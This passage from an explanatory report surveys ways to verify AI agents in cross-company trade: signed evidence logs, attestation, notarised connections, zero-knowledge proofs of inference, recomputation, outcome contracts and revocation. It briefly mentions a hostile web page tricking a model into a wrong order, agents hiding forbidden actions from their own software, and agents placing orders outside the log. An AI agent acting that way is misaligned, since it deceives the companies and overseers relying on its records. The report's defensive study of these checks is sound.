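| One deliberate fault in a valid bundle | 17 | Rejected all 17 |
| Valid evidence from the wrong context | 250 | Rejected 240; accepted 10 under a policy that skipped the delegation check |
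| The wrong laboratory result for the right case and examination | 100 | Accepted all 100 |
| Wrong earlier evidence, after a repair | 200 | Rejected all 200 |
| Corrupted files, before a repair | 400 | Rejected 120; the other 280 caused program errors |
| The same corrupted files, after the repair | 400 | Rejected all 400 |

In the most instructive example, the researchers replaced the laboratory result that an insurance claim referred to with another genuine result for the same case and examination. All the signatures and log proofs were valid. The verifier checked that the result was of the right type and belonged to the right case, but not that it was the one the claim referred to.

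The same flaw could affect the bearings order. The supplier might make two offers under one order number, at €11 and €12 per bearing. If the invoice referred only to the order number, someone could attach the manager's approval of the €11 offer to an invoice for the €12 one. Alshammari and Bahsi repaired the flaw by including a signed reference to the exact earlier message, its sender's key and its place in the log. The original 17 tests missed the flaw because each damaged a piece of evidence or broke a link, and none replaced a piece of evidence with a different, intact one.

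They also tested signed receipts in 2,000 checks. The verifier accepted all 400 correct sets of evidence and rejected every altered receipt. It accepted a missing receipt only where the policy made receipts optional. In a related test of issuing receipts, the system refused ten messages because they failed a workflow check, but only after adding them to the log. An order's presence in the log would therefore not show that the supplier had accepted it.

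These results do not give an error rate for real disputes, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and reused a small set of invented contexts many times.

#### Speed and size

The timing tests ran on one personal computer and used 300 invented medical cases with four bundles each. With every check switched on, verifying an insurance claim took a median of 930 milliseconds, compared with about 650 for each of the other three kinds of message. Claims take longer partly because the verifier also checks the laboratory result behind them.

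Skipping the checkpoint history cut the time to check a claim to 352 milliseconds. Dropping any other single requirement made no detectable difference. A full repeat on the same cases gave medians 1.4% to 2.9% lower. A separate test on 30 cases found no clear difference between checking a claim alone and checking it after the other three messages.

Checking the history is slow because the verifier reads every record, checks two signatures on each, and does all of this twice for each claim. In a separate profiling test, a history of 1,200 records took 583 milliseconds, and signature checks accounted for more than four-fifths of that time. If the time grew in proportion to the number of records, a history of 1,048,576 records would take about eight and a half minutes, while the log proof would still need only 20 hashes. A verifier could avoid most of this work by remembering which records it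 had already checked, and Alshammari and Bahsi plan to make this part faster.

Increasing the message from 1 to 64 kibibytes, or the delegation chain from one mandate to four, had little effect on the time and did not steadily increase it. A claim and its laboratory result together took up about 12 kilobytes, plus 1.3 megabytes for a history that all the cases shared. Storage and computing would cost very little compared with a €110,000 order, but the tests did not measure the cost of managing keys or getting companies to agree on policies.

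The prototype also falls short of what a dispute between real companies would require. The same process kept the log and signed as the witness, so the witness was not independent, nor did it check that new checkpoints were consistent with old ones. The bundle includes the public keys, so a reviewer must compare them with a copy from a separate trusted source. Otherwise, a forger could supply false signatures with matching keys. Organisations that use the prototype must make their own arrangements for replacing and withdrawing keys.

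### InterSAGE as a design

Alshammari and Bahsi check evidence about single messages, while Zou and colleagues try to cover an agent's whole lifecycle, from registration to payment. InterSAGE adds signed claims about what an agent can do. For example, a sales agent that claims it can take payments would show a credential that the payment company had signed for that agent. Another agent could not use a copy, because the credential names its holder.

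Zou and colleagues propose InterSAGE but do not evaluate it, leaving formal proofs, speed measurements and simulated attacks to later work. They compare it favourably with several other systems, based on their reading of the designs rather than on tests.

Some parts of InterSAGE's design look doubtful. When two agents meet, each signs a random number it chose itself. An impostor could record a reply and send it again later, and an agent that had never seen that number could not tell that the reply was old. The usual solution is for each agent to sign a number chosen by the other. InterSAGE also computes a "shared secret" from values the agents have just sent each other, so anyone listening could compute it too, unless another layer encrypted the exchange.

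InterSAGE's rule for permissions could also cause trouble in trade. It limits a session to permissions that both agents hold, and a responding agent's own policy can narrow them further. But a buyer and a seller usually need different permissions. If the purchasing agent may place orders but not issue quotes, and the sales agent may issue quotes but not place orders, the session would allow neither action. More detailed specifications might fix all of these problems. For now, InterSAGE is more useful as a list of what a complete system should cover than as a design to install.

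### MolTrust as a working service

MolTrust has run as a live service since March 2026, according to Kroehl, who works for the company behind it. Its main credential, the Agent Authorization Envelope, lists what an agent may do, under which conditions and until when. The conditions can include a limit on what the agent may spend alone and a higher threshold above which a person must approve. The manufacturer could let its agent place orders of up to €5,000 freely, require extra checks on orders between €5,000 and €50,000, and require a manager's approval for anything larger.

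MolTrust's interaction records would suit the bearings order well. The manufacturer's agent signs the record of the deal, and the supplier's agent then signs both the record and that signature. Each company holds the other's signature on the same text, so neither can later produce a different version. MolTrust groups these records into batches and publishes a hash of each batch on Base, a public blockchain. If MolTrust later changed an old record, the batch would no longer match its published hash.

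Its trust scores are less portable. MolTrust calculates a score from 0 to 100, mostly from endorsements by other agents. It requires at least three endorsers and heavily penalises agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three fields of activity, to make endorsements harder to fake. But some agents that it chose at launch have a guaranteed minimum score. TrustScout, for example, cannot fall below 85, whatever its penalties. A supplier that relied on the score would be relying on MolTrust's judgement, which it could not check from signatures alone. Kroehl accepts that others may calculate different scores from the same records.

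As evidence that the system works, Kroehl offers a live service and five published test cases that also work with independently built software. These show that different programs can read MolTrust's credentials, but not that the system withstands determined attackers, and Kroehl acknowledges that large-scale adversarial testing is still to come. MolTrust's scanner has indexed 44,355 agents, but it takes them from a separate public registry whether or not they use MolTrust.

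MolTrust can also monitor an agent from the operating system and report forbidden actions that the agent's own software hides. An outside company would still need proof that the monitor was running.

### What signatures cannot prove

A signature shows that the holder of a key committed to a statement, but the statement may still be false. If the manufacturer's warehouse agent signs a record that 9,000 bearings arrived when the lorry delivered 10,000, the signature will be valid and the log will preserve the wrong count.

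Zou and colleagues claim too much when they conclude from a valid signature that the named agent performed the recorded action. Their design keeps the signing key out of the agent's reach, which protects old entries if someone takes over the agent. But they say the guarantee lasts only until the breach. After that, an attacker who controls the agent might obtain valid signatures on misleading entries.

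A log can also be accurate but incomplete. The purchasing agent might use a password for the supplier's website to place a second order outside its normal runtime, and that order would never enter the manufacturer's log. Every proof from the log would still pass verification. The supplier's copy of the order could reveal the gap, but if neither company had kept a record, there would be nothing to compare. Alshammari and Bahsi therefore do not treat a missing bundle as proof that an event did or did not happen.

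Signatures also cannot settle what a word means. In the dispute over the order's "deadline", a good bundle could prove that the manufacturer's agent wrote the order, that the agent had authority to do so, and that the supplier admitted the order for processing, but not whether the date was for delivery or dispatch.

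## Checking what ran on another party's machine

A signed record shows who made a statement, but not which software produced it. Cloud A could charge the pump manufacturer for a leading model and secretly run a cheaper one. The supplier could approve one version of the purchasing agent and then unknowingly deal with another. Neither company can inspect cloud A's machines. They could get a signed report from the hardware, have a third party take part in the agent's connections, require a mathematical proof, or run the computation again. Or they could check only whether the right bearings arrived.

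### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, about which software is running on a machine. The agent runs in a protected area known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the chip encrypts so that the host's own software can't read it. RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, describes how a report gets from the chip to the relying party. For the purchasing agent, the steps could be:

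1. As the protected area starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The supplier sends a new random number. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and the agent's public key.
3. A verifier checks that the chip maker certified the signing key, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
4. The verifier sends the supplier a signed result, and the supplier decides whether that is good enough for this order.

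The random number again stops the host from reusing an old answer, and the agent's key ties the report to this connection, so the host can't use a report from a different machine. RFC 9334 also lets an agent collect a result in advance and present it like a passport. That would be convenient for an agent with 400 suppliers, but the result could be out of date.

A valid report shows that approved software started on a genuine chip with its protections on, but not that the software behaved well afterwards. The measurement would be the same if a hostile web page had tricked the model into ordering the wrong bearings.

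The large clouds' products differ mainly in who vouches for the report.

| Service | Who certifies the signing key | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | The software image loaded into an isolated virtual machine |
| Protected virtual machines on AMD chips, at AWS, Microsoft and Google | AMD | The software that starts the virtual machine |
| Protected virtual machines on Intel chips, at Microsoft and Google | Intel | The software that starts the virtual machine |
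| Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips | Nvidia | The chip's firmware and security settings |

With Nitro Enclaves, AWS signs the evidence about its own machines, so that evidence is of little use in a dispute with AWS. Microsoft and Google both host machines and run services that verify attestation reports, so a customer who distrusts either as a host should have someone else check the reports. A model on an Nvidia chip needs two reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the AI chip. Neither identifies the model unless the software in the virtual machine hashes the weights as it loads them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says that this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

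Attestation slows agents only modestly. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a task takes up to 1.3 times as long on protected hardware as on ordinary hardware. A host can also repeat the check while the agent runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that detects a change in half a second on average if it checks every second, and in five seconds if it checks every ten. In a controlled study with checks every second, the slowdown rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4% with 500.

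Laboratories have their own reason to use protected hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure model weights as well as users' data.

The method is weakest when the host is the suspect, because a host always has physical access to its own machines. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment could defeat the memory protection on up-to-date Intel and AMD chips, and in some cases extract the keys that sign reports. With such a key, a host could issue convincing reports for software on an unprotected machine. Chip makers generally exclude these attacks from their security promises. For example, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia puts sophisticated physical attacks outside the H100's declared scope.

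Attestation is therefore good evidence that hackers and curious employees have not compromised a machine at a well-run cloud, which also has a reputation to lose. It is much weaker evidence when the host is an unknown company with one server. The supplier could accept only machines that a large cloud confirms are in its buildings, but it would then be relying on a host's word again.

### Notarised connections

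If the purchasing agent calls a laboratory's model over the internet, the manufacturer can't attest the laboratory's servers without the laboratory's help, but it can still prove what they returned.

A saved copy of the exchange would not be enough. Web connections use an encryption protocol called TLS, in which both ends hold the keys that protect the messages. The manufacturer could therefore use its keys to invent a reply from the laboratory. A notarised connection prevents this by splitting the client's keys between the agent's host and an outside notary:

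1. The host and the notary jointly open a connection to the laboratory's server. Neither can do it alone.
2. The server replies as it would to any customer. The host can read the reply, but the notary can't.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The host shows the supplier selected parts, such as the model's answer, and hides its access key and price limit. The supplier checks those parts against the notary's signature.

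This proves that a server at the laboratory's address gave this answer to this request, but not which model the server ran. The supplier still has to trust both the laboratory and the notary, because a notary that colluded with the host could help it forge any conversation.

*TessPay* (2026) applies the technique to payments. Its design notarises the delegation of a task, the call to the model and the call to an outside tool, and releases the money only after checking all three. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a simpler option for cases where the service the agent calls is willing to cooperate. That service signs a receipt for what the agent did, so the agent's host cannot change the record without detection.

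### How VET combines the checks

Grigor and colleagues built VET to let outsiders check an agent without trusting its host. They assume that the host may swap models, change inputs or invent outputs, but that the model provider and other outside services behave correctly.

Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the method for checking each one. The entry for a model might give the server's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document, so changing the model changes the identifier, much as a software update might in InterSAGE. When the agent acts, its host collects a proof for each model call and tool call. A verifier checks every proof and then checks that the steps fit together. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof is secure against any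 attacker who can't break any of the individual proofs, so one weak method weakens the whole proof.

One study compared direct calls, notarised calls and calls through a TEE proxy, a protected machine that forwards requests and signs what passes through. The proxy is faster than a notary but has to read all the traffic, including access keys. In the tests, each new request was 500 bytes and each reply about a kilobyte.

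| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

Notarised calls slow down over a conversation because the agent sends the whole history each time, and the notary's work grows with the amount of text. The slowdown was below a factor of three for every model's first message, but above three for four of the five models by the 32nd message. Grigor and colleagues describe it as typically below three. Over a whole 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the slowdown was about a factor of 2.4. Running the notary inside a TEE, which makes it harder to corrupt, added 12% to the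 session.

These messages were much shorter than those of a typical working agent. The researchers' own notary accepted up to 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens, while the public one accepted requests of only up to 4 kilobytes. An agent that reads long contracts would need to summarise its history or use a notary with a higher limit. The GPT-4o calls went through an intermediary called RedPill, so a proof would have certified RedPill's server and not OpenAI's.

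Nobody seems to have published the same measurements for 2026 models. Since the added time depends on the text, not the model's size, a faster model would slow down by a larger percentage.

To test a complete agent, the researchers built VeriTrade, which trades digital assets. It fetches public market prices through a TEE proxy and notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, because those calls include an access key and may include private instructions. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 through the proxy. That delay is acceptable for an agent that trades occasionally, and would be for one that buys bearings.

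VET doesn't stop a host from choosing which results to show. The manufacturer could ask the model ten times, keep the answer it liked best and present a valid proof of it. It could also reuse an old proof, because VET doesn't check when the exchange took place. VET also doesn't yet cover agents that run several models or tools in parallel. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim that VET authenticates individual outputs, but not that it makes an agent independent of its host.

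### Zero-knowledge proofs

A laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a reply, while keeping the model's weights secret. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. For each reply, it records the calculation as numbers that must satisfy a long list of equations, and produces a short proof that they do. The customer checks this proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply.

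It is possible to check a calculation with far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed choosing a random column of numbers r and checking whether

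A(Br) = Cr.

This check takes only three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks of this kind for the whole model.

The customer relies on the cryptography, the software that checks the proof, and whoever says that the fingerprint belongs to the advertised model, but no longer has to trust the host or a chip maker.

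Grigor and colleagues considered such proofs practical only for models about the size of GPT-2, a view that was out of date within a year. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and several outside collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026, and Solberg (2026) published a related system, *Sable*, the same month. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so it is meant for open-weight models, whose weights are not secret.

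| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main test | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
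| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

The FlashProve speeds come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). They are measured against a fast public engine, while Solberg used his own engine as the baseline, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one AI chip, but it works in batches of 24 requests, and a full batch takes nearly four minutes at that rate. Progress has still been fast, since an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

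Both systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. The two versions often choose different words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched FlashProve's version. This is unsurprising because, according to Solberg, FlashProve's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,100 attempts.

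An honest laboratory would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its replies. This need not make the answers much worse. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals.

Another solution is to prove only random samples of the calculation the service actually ran. *FlashProve-Next* does this and allows for normal rounding errors in each sample. If half the work is wrong, one random sample misses the fault with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a cheat who could try 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion. But at this default setting, a provider could get just under half the work wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 105 to 691. The prototype, built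 by Song, an independent researcher, took 450 seconds to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the design is far from ready for a large commercial model.

Checking a sample of a calculation can be much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B inference with an older system, zkLLM. The paper's sampling method took about six milliseconds to commit to the calculation and less than that to produce a proof for one path through the network. This proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and it supports a weaker claim because it leaves most of the calculation unchecked.

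A larger gap remains for agents, because existing zero-knowledge systems cover a single run of the model and leave out the rest of the provider's service (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). A dishonest provider could invent a tool's result, run the right model on it and produce a valid proof of that run. If the invented result gave 200 bearings in stock when there were 20,000, the proof would confirm only that the model had responded to the number 200.

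### Recomputation

An auditor can avoid most of this mathematics by running the model again:

1. The agent's host records the complete prompt, the tool results, the settings and the random seed used to choose words.
2. The auditor loads the same model on a machine it trusts.
3. It runs the model on the recorded input and compares the outputs.

A match shows that this model gives this answer to this input. The auditor has to trust its own machine and the record of the input, but not the machine that did the original work. Each check takes about as much computation as the original run.

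An auditor can save computation by rerunning only a random sample of decisions. If the auditor reruns 5% of decisions and cloud A substitutes a cheaper model in 100 of them, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But the auditor would miss a single substitution on an important order 95% of the time. Random audits are therefore much better at deterring routine cheating than at protecting a particular purchase.

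Outputs may differ even when everyone is honest, because computers round as they calculate and the result depends on the order of the operations. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A server may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles more customers at once. If two possible words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change every word after it.

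Auditors can instead compare the model's internal values and allow small differences, as a system called TOPLOC does. But a tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary rounding differences may also hide slight tampering. A model that computes in whole numbers, such as Sable's, would remove this problem because its output depends only on its inputs.

The auditor also needs access to the model. An auditor can download an open-weight model and rerun a decision years later, but only the laboratory can rerun a closed model, and it may have shut that model down by the time a dispute begins.

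### Checking the outcome

Even perfect evidence of how the purchasing agent ran would not show that the bearings arrived. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studied a similar problem in computer networks. Each agent controlled one router, a device that directs network traffic. An agent could change its own router successfully without knowing whether the whole network now worked.

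The EvidenceNet system does not let agents declare their own success. A "completion contract" lists the observations that must hold at the end of a task. For each one, it specifies the router to query, the exact query, the result that counts as success and how recent the result must be. A trusted program collects the results and marks them as out of date whenever an agent makes another change. The task is complete only if every observation passes and a separate AI model, which can't overrule a failed check, also judges the task complete.

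Zhang and colleagues replayed 45 sets of configuration commands on live test networks. The networks worked as intended in 32 cases and failed in 13, and EvidenceNet judged all 45 correctly. A method that used only the record of the agents' actions rejected all 45. That method had no observations from after the changes, so the comparison shows that it helps to check the network after a change, but not that EvidenceNet is better than other methods that do this.

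Another test used 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A model that read only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected them all.

The AI verifier was much less useful. The researchers altered 24 sets of evidence in four ways that the fixed rules didn't cover, such as presenting a summary as raw output. Two models each accepted all 24, while a simple checker written for those defects rejected them all. Companies should write an explicit rule for any fault they can define in advance, rather than rely on a second AI model to notice it.

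EvidenceNet could also request repairs. The researchers tested three faults, three times each. One round of repairs restored the network in all nine runs, though each repair sent commands to all three routers when only one was faulty.

For the bearings, a completion contract could require a count from the manufacturer's warehouse, a delivery scan from the carrier and a weight from an independent weighbridge, all dated after the lorry arrived. If each bearing weighs 200 grams, 10,000 weigh two tonnes and 9,000 weigh 1.8 tonnes, so the weighbridge could expose a false count. The supplier's own message that it had delivered the goods would not satisfy the contract, because it comes from none of these three sources.

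The two companies would have to agree on who collects this evidence. EvidenceNet assumes that its collecting program is honest and that no router lies, which is reasonable within one well-run network but weak between a buyer and a seller. Its tests also used small networks and six tasks. A good outcome does not show that the process was sound, because the right bearings could arrive on time even if someone had read the manufacturer's price limit and used it to charge €12 each instead of €11.

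### Choosing a check for each step

Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 US cents for a 4,096-token request. If the purchasing agent made five such requests, proving them all would cost 32 cents, which is trivial for a €110,000 order but more than the average transaction of 30 cents on the marketplace Agent.market. For the manufacturer, having to use an open-weight model in a whole-number version would be a greater obstacle than the price.

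Many small steps need only a record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a prototype that records an agent's actions and checks the trace, adding about 2.7 milliseconds each time. In *Agent-OSI*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also find that signed logs add very little delay. Such logs support a later audit but do not prove that the work was correct.

Important steps may need two methods that fail in different ways. For example, a stolen chip key would defeat attestation, but someone checking the warehouse could still see whether the bearings had arrived. The matches for the purchase are suggestions, and the costs come from prototypes or small tests.

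| Stakes | Step in the purchase | Suggested check | Added cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent reads stock records and asks for prices | A recorded and signed trace | About 3 milliseconds | The manufacturer's runtime could record something false |
| Medium | A closed model chooses a supplier for a €5,000 order | A notarised connection to the laboratory | 0.7 to 4.8 seconds per message with Claude Haiku 4.5 | The laboratory could run a different model |
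| Medium | The supplier's agent applies agreed rules on delivery promises | Attestation, repeated while the agent runs | 1% to 4% for repeated checks, plus up to 30% for protected hardware | A dishonest host could tamper with the chip |
| High | An open-weight model commits the manufacturer to a €110,000 order | A cryptographic proof of the model's calculation, or recomputation before the order becomes binding | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens with Sable, or about one extra run | The model could have received false stock data |
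| High | The payment company releases the money | Delivery evidence from several named sources | Not measured | The sources could collude or count wrongly |

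## Who issues, recognises and revokes the proofs

Every check on the bearings order ends at a trust root, which is something the supplier has to accept without further proof, such as the manufacturer's public key, a notary's signature or a chip maker's certificate. The supplier can verify mathematically that a key signed a mandate, but not that the key belongs to a pump manufacturer in Germany. Someone has to establish who owns the key and announce when that changes.

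Regular trading partners can handle proofs themselves by exchanging public keys when they sign their supply contract. But a supplier that gets an order from a stranger's agent needs an issuer that has checked who the stranger is, a list of issuers worth accepting, a log that neither company controls, and somewhere to take a dispute. Each of these costs money, mostly for staff rather than computing.

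### Four kinds of registry

A registry of agents could belong to a platform, an industry consortium or a state, or it could sit on a public ledger such as a blockchain.

| Registry | Who can exclude an agent | Who can check that decision | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The platform, and the customer that sets its rules | Usually only those two | Customers, through subscriptions |
| Industry consortium | The members, under rules they have agreed | The members, and outsiders if the consortium publishes its records | Members, through fees |
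| State scheme | A public authority | Courts, and the public where the law requires openness | Taxpayers or applicants |
| Public ledger | Nobody can delete an entry alone, but any relying party can ignore it | Anyone can check the entry, but not a relying party's private reasons | Whoever registers the agent, through transaction fees |

Platforms are building registries fastest. Biometric Update's *Identity emerges as governance layer for agentic AI* describes a planned link between Google and Okta, an identity company. Okta will import agents built on Google's platform into a central directory and tie each one to a human owner. When outside agents use Google's services, Okta will decide whether to admit them, and Google's gateway will enforce the decision. If the gateway blocked the supplier's agent, the supplier might not know which company to complain to, and neither company would have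 to explain the decision.

A consortium has written rules, but its members may compete with the applicant. A group of established bearing makers, for example, could find reasons to keep out a cheaper newcomer. A state scheme offers an appeal to the courts, though mainly to people and companies within that state's jurisdiction.

An agent registered on a public ledger could still be excluded in practice. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, notes that ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, establishes only that an identity exists. A supplier can't investigate tens of thousands of entries, so it would probably use a service that filters them, and that service could leave the agent out of its results.

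### How the web chooses its issuers

The web has had to solve the same problem. A website shows each visitor's browser a certificate, a signed statement linking the site's address to a public key. Dozens of organisations issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. Anyone can start issuing them, but a browser will show a security warning if the issuer isn't on its list of accepted issuers. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the lists that most devices use.

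Any listed issuer can vouch for any address, so one careless issuer puts every website at risk. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created a false certificate for Google's sites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google then designed public append-only logs of certificates. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed confirmation from such logs.

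The logs expose false certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without permission. Cloudflare runs a certificate log, yet it learned of the problem only when outsiders reported it in September 2025. The risk was limited because Google, Apple and Mozilla did not include Fina on their lists of trusted issuers, although Microsoft did.

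In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large American issuer. Google did this because Entrust had repeatedly broken industry rules over six years and failed to make promised improvements, although there had been no break-in. Mozilla made a similar decision a month later. Chrome kept accepting certificates until they expired if the public logs had timestamped them by 11 November 2024, which gave Entrust's customers time to find another issuer. The timestamps also prevented Entrust from backdating new certificates to get around the deadline. In January 2025 the rival issuer Sectigo announced that it was buying Entrust's public certificate business.

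Outsiders could check much of the case against Entrust, because issuers report their mistakes and answer questions on a public forum. But Entrust had no independent body to appeal to, and Google was judging a competitor, since it also issues certificates.

The EU has tried to limit this power with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Browser makers may take precautions if they have well-founded security concerns, but a public authority can then investigate and ask them to stop. In 2023, hundreds of security researchers warned that an earlier draft would make it harder to remove a bad issuer. Fina was on the EU's list of approved issuers, which suggests that government approval cannot replace browser makers' own checks.

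Agents could end up with a similar system. The Indian supplier is unlikely to compare dozens of issuers of agent identities, and would probably accept the default list in its office software, its cloud's gateway or its payment service. A few companies could therefore decide which issuers are accepted, even if there are many issuers.

### Revoking authority while agents are working

A certificate's issuer can revoke it before it expires, for instance if someone steals the private key. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when the revocation check got no answer, because otherwise a fault at the issuer would make its customers' websites unreachable. An attacker who can block the check can therefore keep using a revoked certificate. The industry has responded by shortening the life of certificates. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. If a thief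 steals a key at a random time, a certificate issued for the maximum period has on average 100 days left under the 200-day limit and 23.5 under the 47-day limit.

MolTrust, the agent identity service that Kroehl's company runs, treats authority as invalid if it can't reach the revocation service. This is safer, but it makes trade depend on one more server. In Kroehl's example, a bank issues the mandate, but the address for checking revocation belongs to MolTrust. If that server failed, relying parties could refuse the agent's orders even if the bank and both clouds were working and every signature was valid. Checking signatures offline doesn't solve this, because a saved copy of a mandate doesn't show whether someone has since revoked it.

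Delegation makes revocation even harder. Suppose the manufacturer withdraws its purchasing agent's €50,000 mandate at 10:00. By then the purchasing agent has authorised a second agent to buy bearings, an order is waiting in the supplier's queue, and the payment company has reserved the money.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual ways of stopping an agent would not be enough. The protocols MCP and A2A both treat cancellation as a request, which may arrive after the work has gone too far. Shutting down the purchasing agent's process does not affect the second agent. Revoking a password stops further use of that password, but not an order that the supplier's system has already accepted. Their September 2026 paper proposes a procedure that would work like this for the purchase:

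1. The manufacturer makes a permanent record, the "cut", that retires the mandate. From then on, nobody can use the mandate to grant new authority.
2. A coordinator finds all the work that depends on the mandate, including tasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations at other companies.
3. Each system that could accept an order or payment installs a "fence", a barrier that rejects anything relying on the old mandate.
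4. The coordinator matches every message sent between the systems with a record that the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
5. Each system signs a statement of what it found, and a verifier combines the statements.

The verifier issues a certificate only if every statement is complete and no work remains open. If it finds work that could still take effect, it reports that the authority has not stopped. If evidence is missing, it reports an indeterminate result, however long it has waited.

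The cut and the fences cannot all happen at once. If the supplier installs its fence at 10:04, its system refuses an order that arrives at 10:05. An order that the system accepted at 10:02 still stands. The supplier must issue a receipt for it, and the manufacturer would have to negotiate a cancellation.

Zhu and Wang also try to avoid stopping too much work. If a sister company had independently authorised the same order, the agent could continue, but only after explicitly switching to that company's mandate. If the order needed approval from both companies, either could end it by withdrawing its approval.

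They tested the procedure on 17 cases. Seven of them tried to complete an action after someone had told the agent to stop.

| What the controller did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The system accepted it both times |
| Made the cut but installed no fence | 1 | The system accepted it |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | The fence blocked it both times |
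| Made the cut and installed a fence, then restarted or used an out-of-date process | 2 | The fence blocked it both times |

The other ten cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reuse a certificate. All 17 cases had the outcome Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang altered to test it.

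These results show that the program follows its own rules and that the fence stops the late action, but not that the procedure works between companies. Zhu and Wang state that the tests never called a remote provider, and the "effects" were harmless records on a local system. MCP and A2A appeared only as labels for types of service.

Real hosts would also have to cooperate. If a host offers no way to install a fence or see what work remains, the result stays indeterminate. Suppose the purchasing agent has unfinished work with 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 95% chance of supplying complete evidence. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The manufacturer might therefore get more protection from short-lived mandates and a spending cap at the payment company, and reserve the full procedure for its largest commitments.

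### Whether verification will concentrate

Any number of companies can issue signatures, but judging whether an agent is reliable may favour a few. Catalini and colleagues express their point that each settled case makes the next one easier to judge as a formula. In simplified form, the cost of judging a case is

cost = (w × t) / (S × χ),

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before the outcome becomes clear, S is the expert's experience, and χ measures how much past cases help. If a case costs a newcomer €60 to judge because it has no past cases (χ = 1), an established service with χ = 3 can judge it for €20. Lower costs make the service safer and cheaper, which attracts more business and so more cases to learn from.

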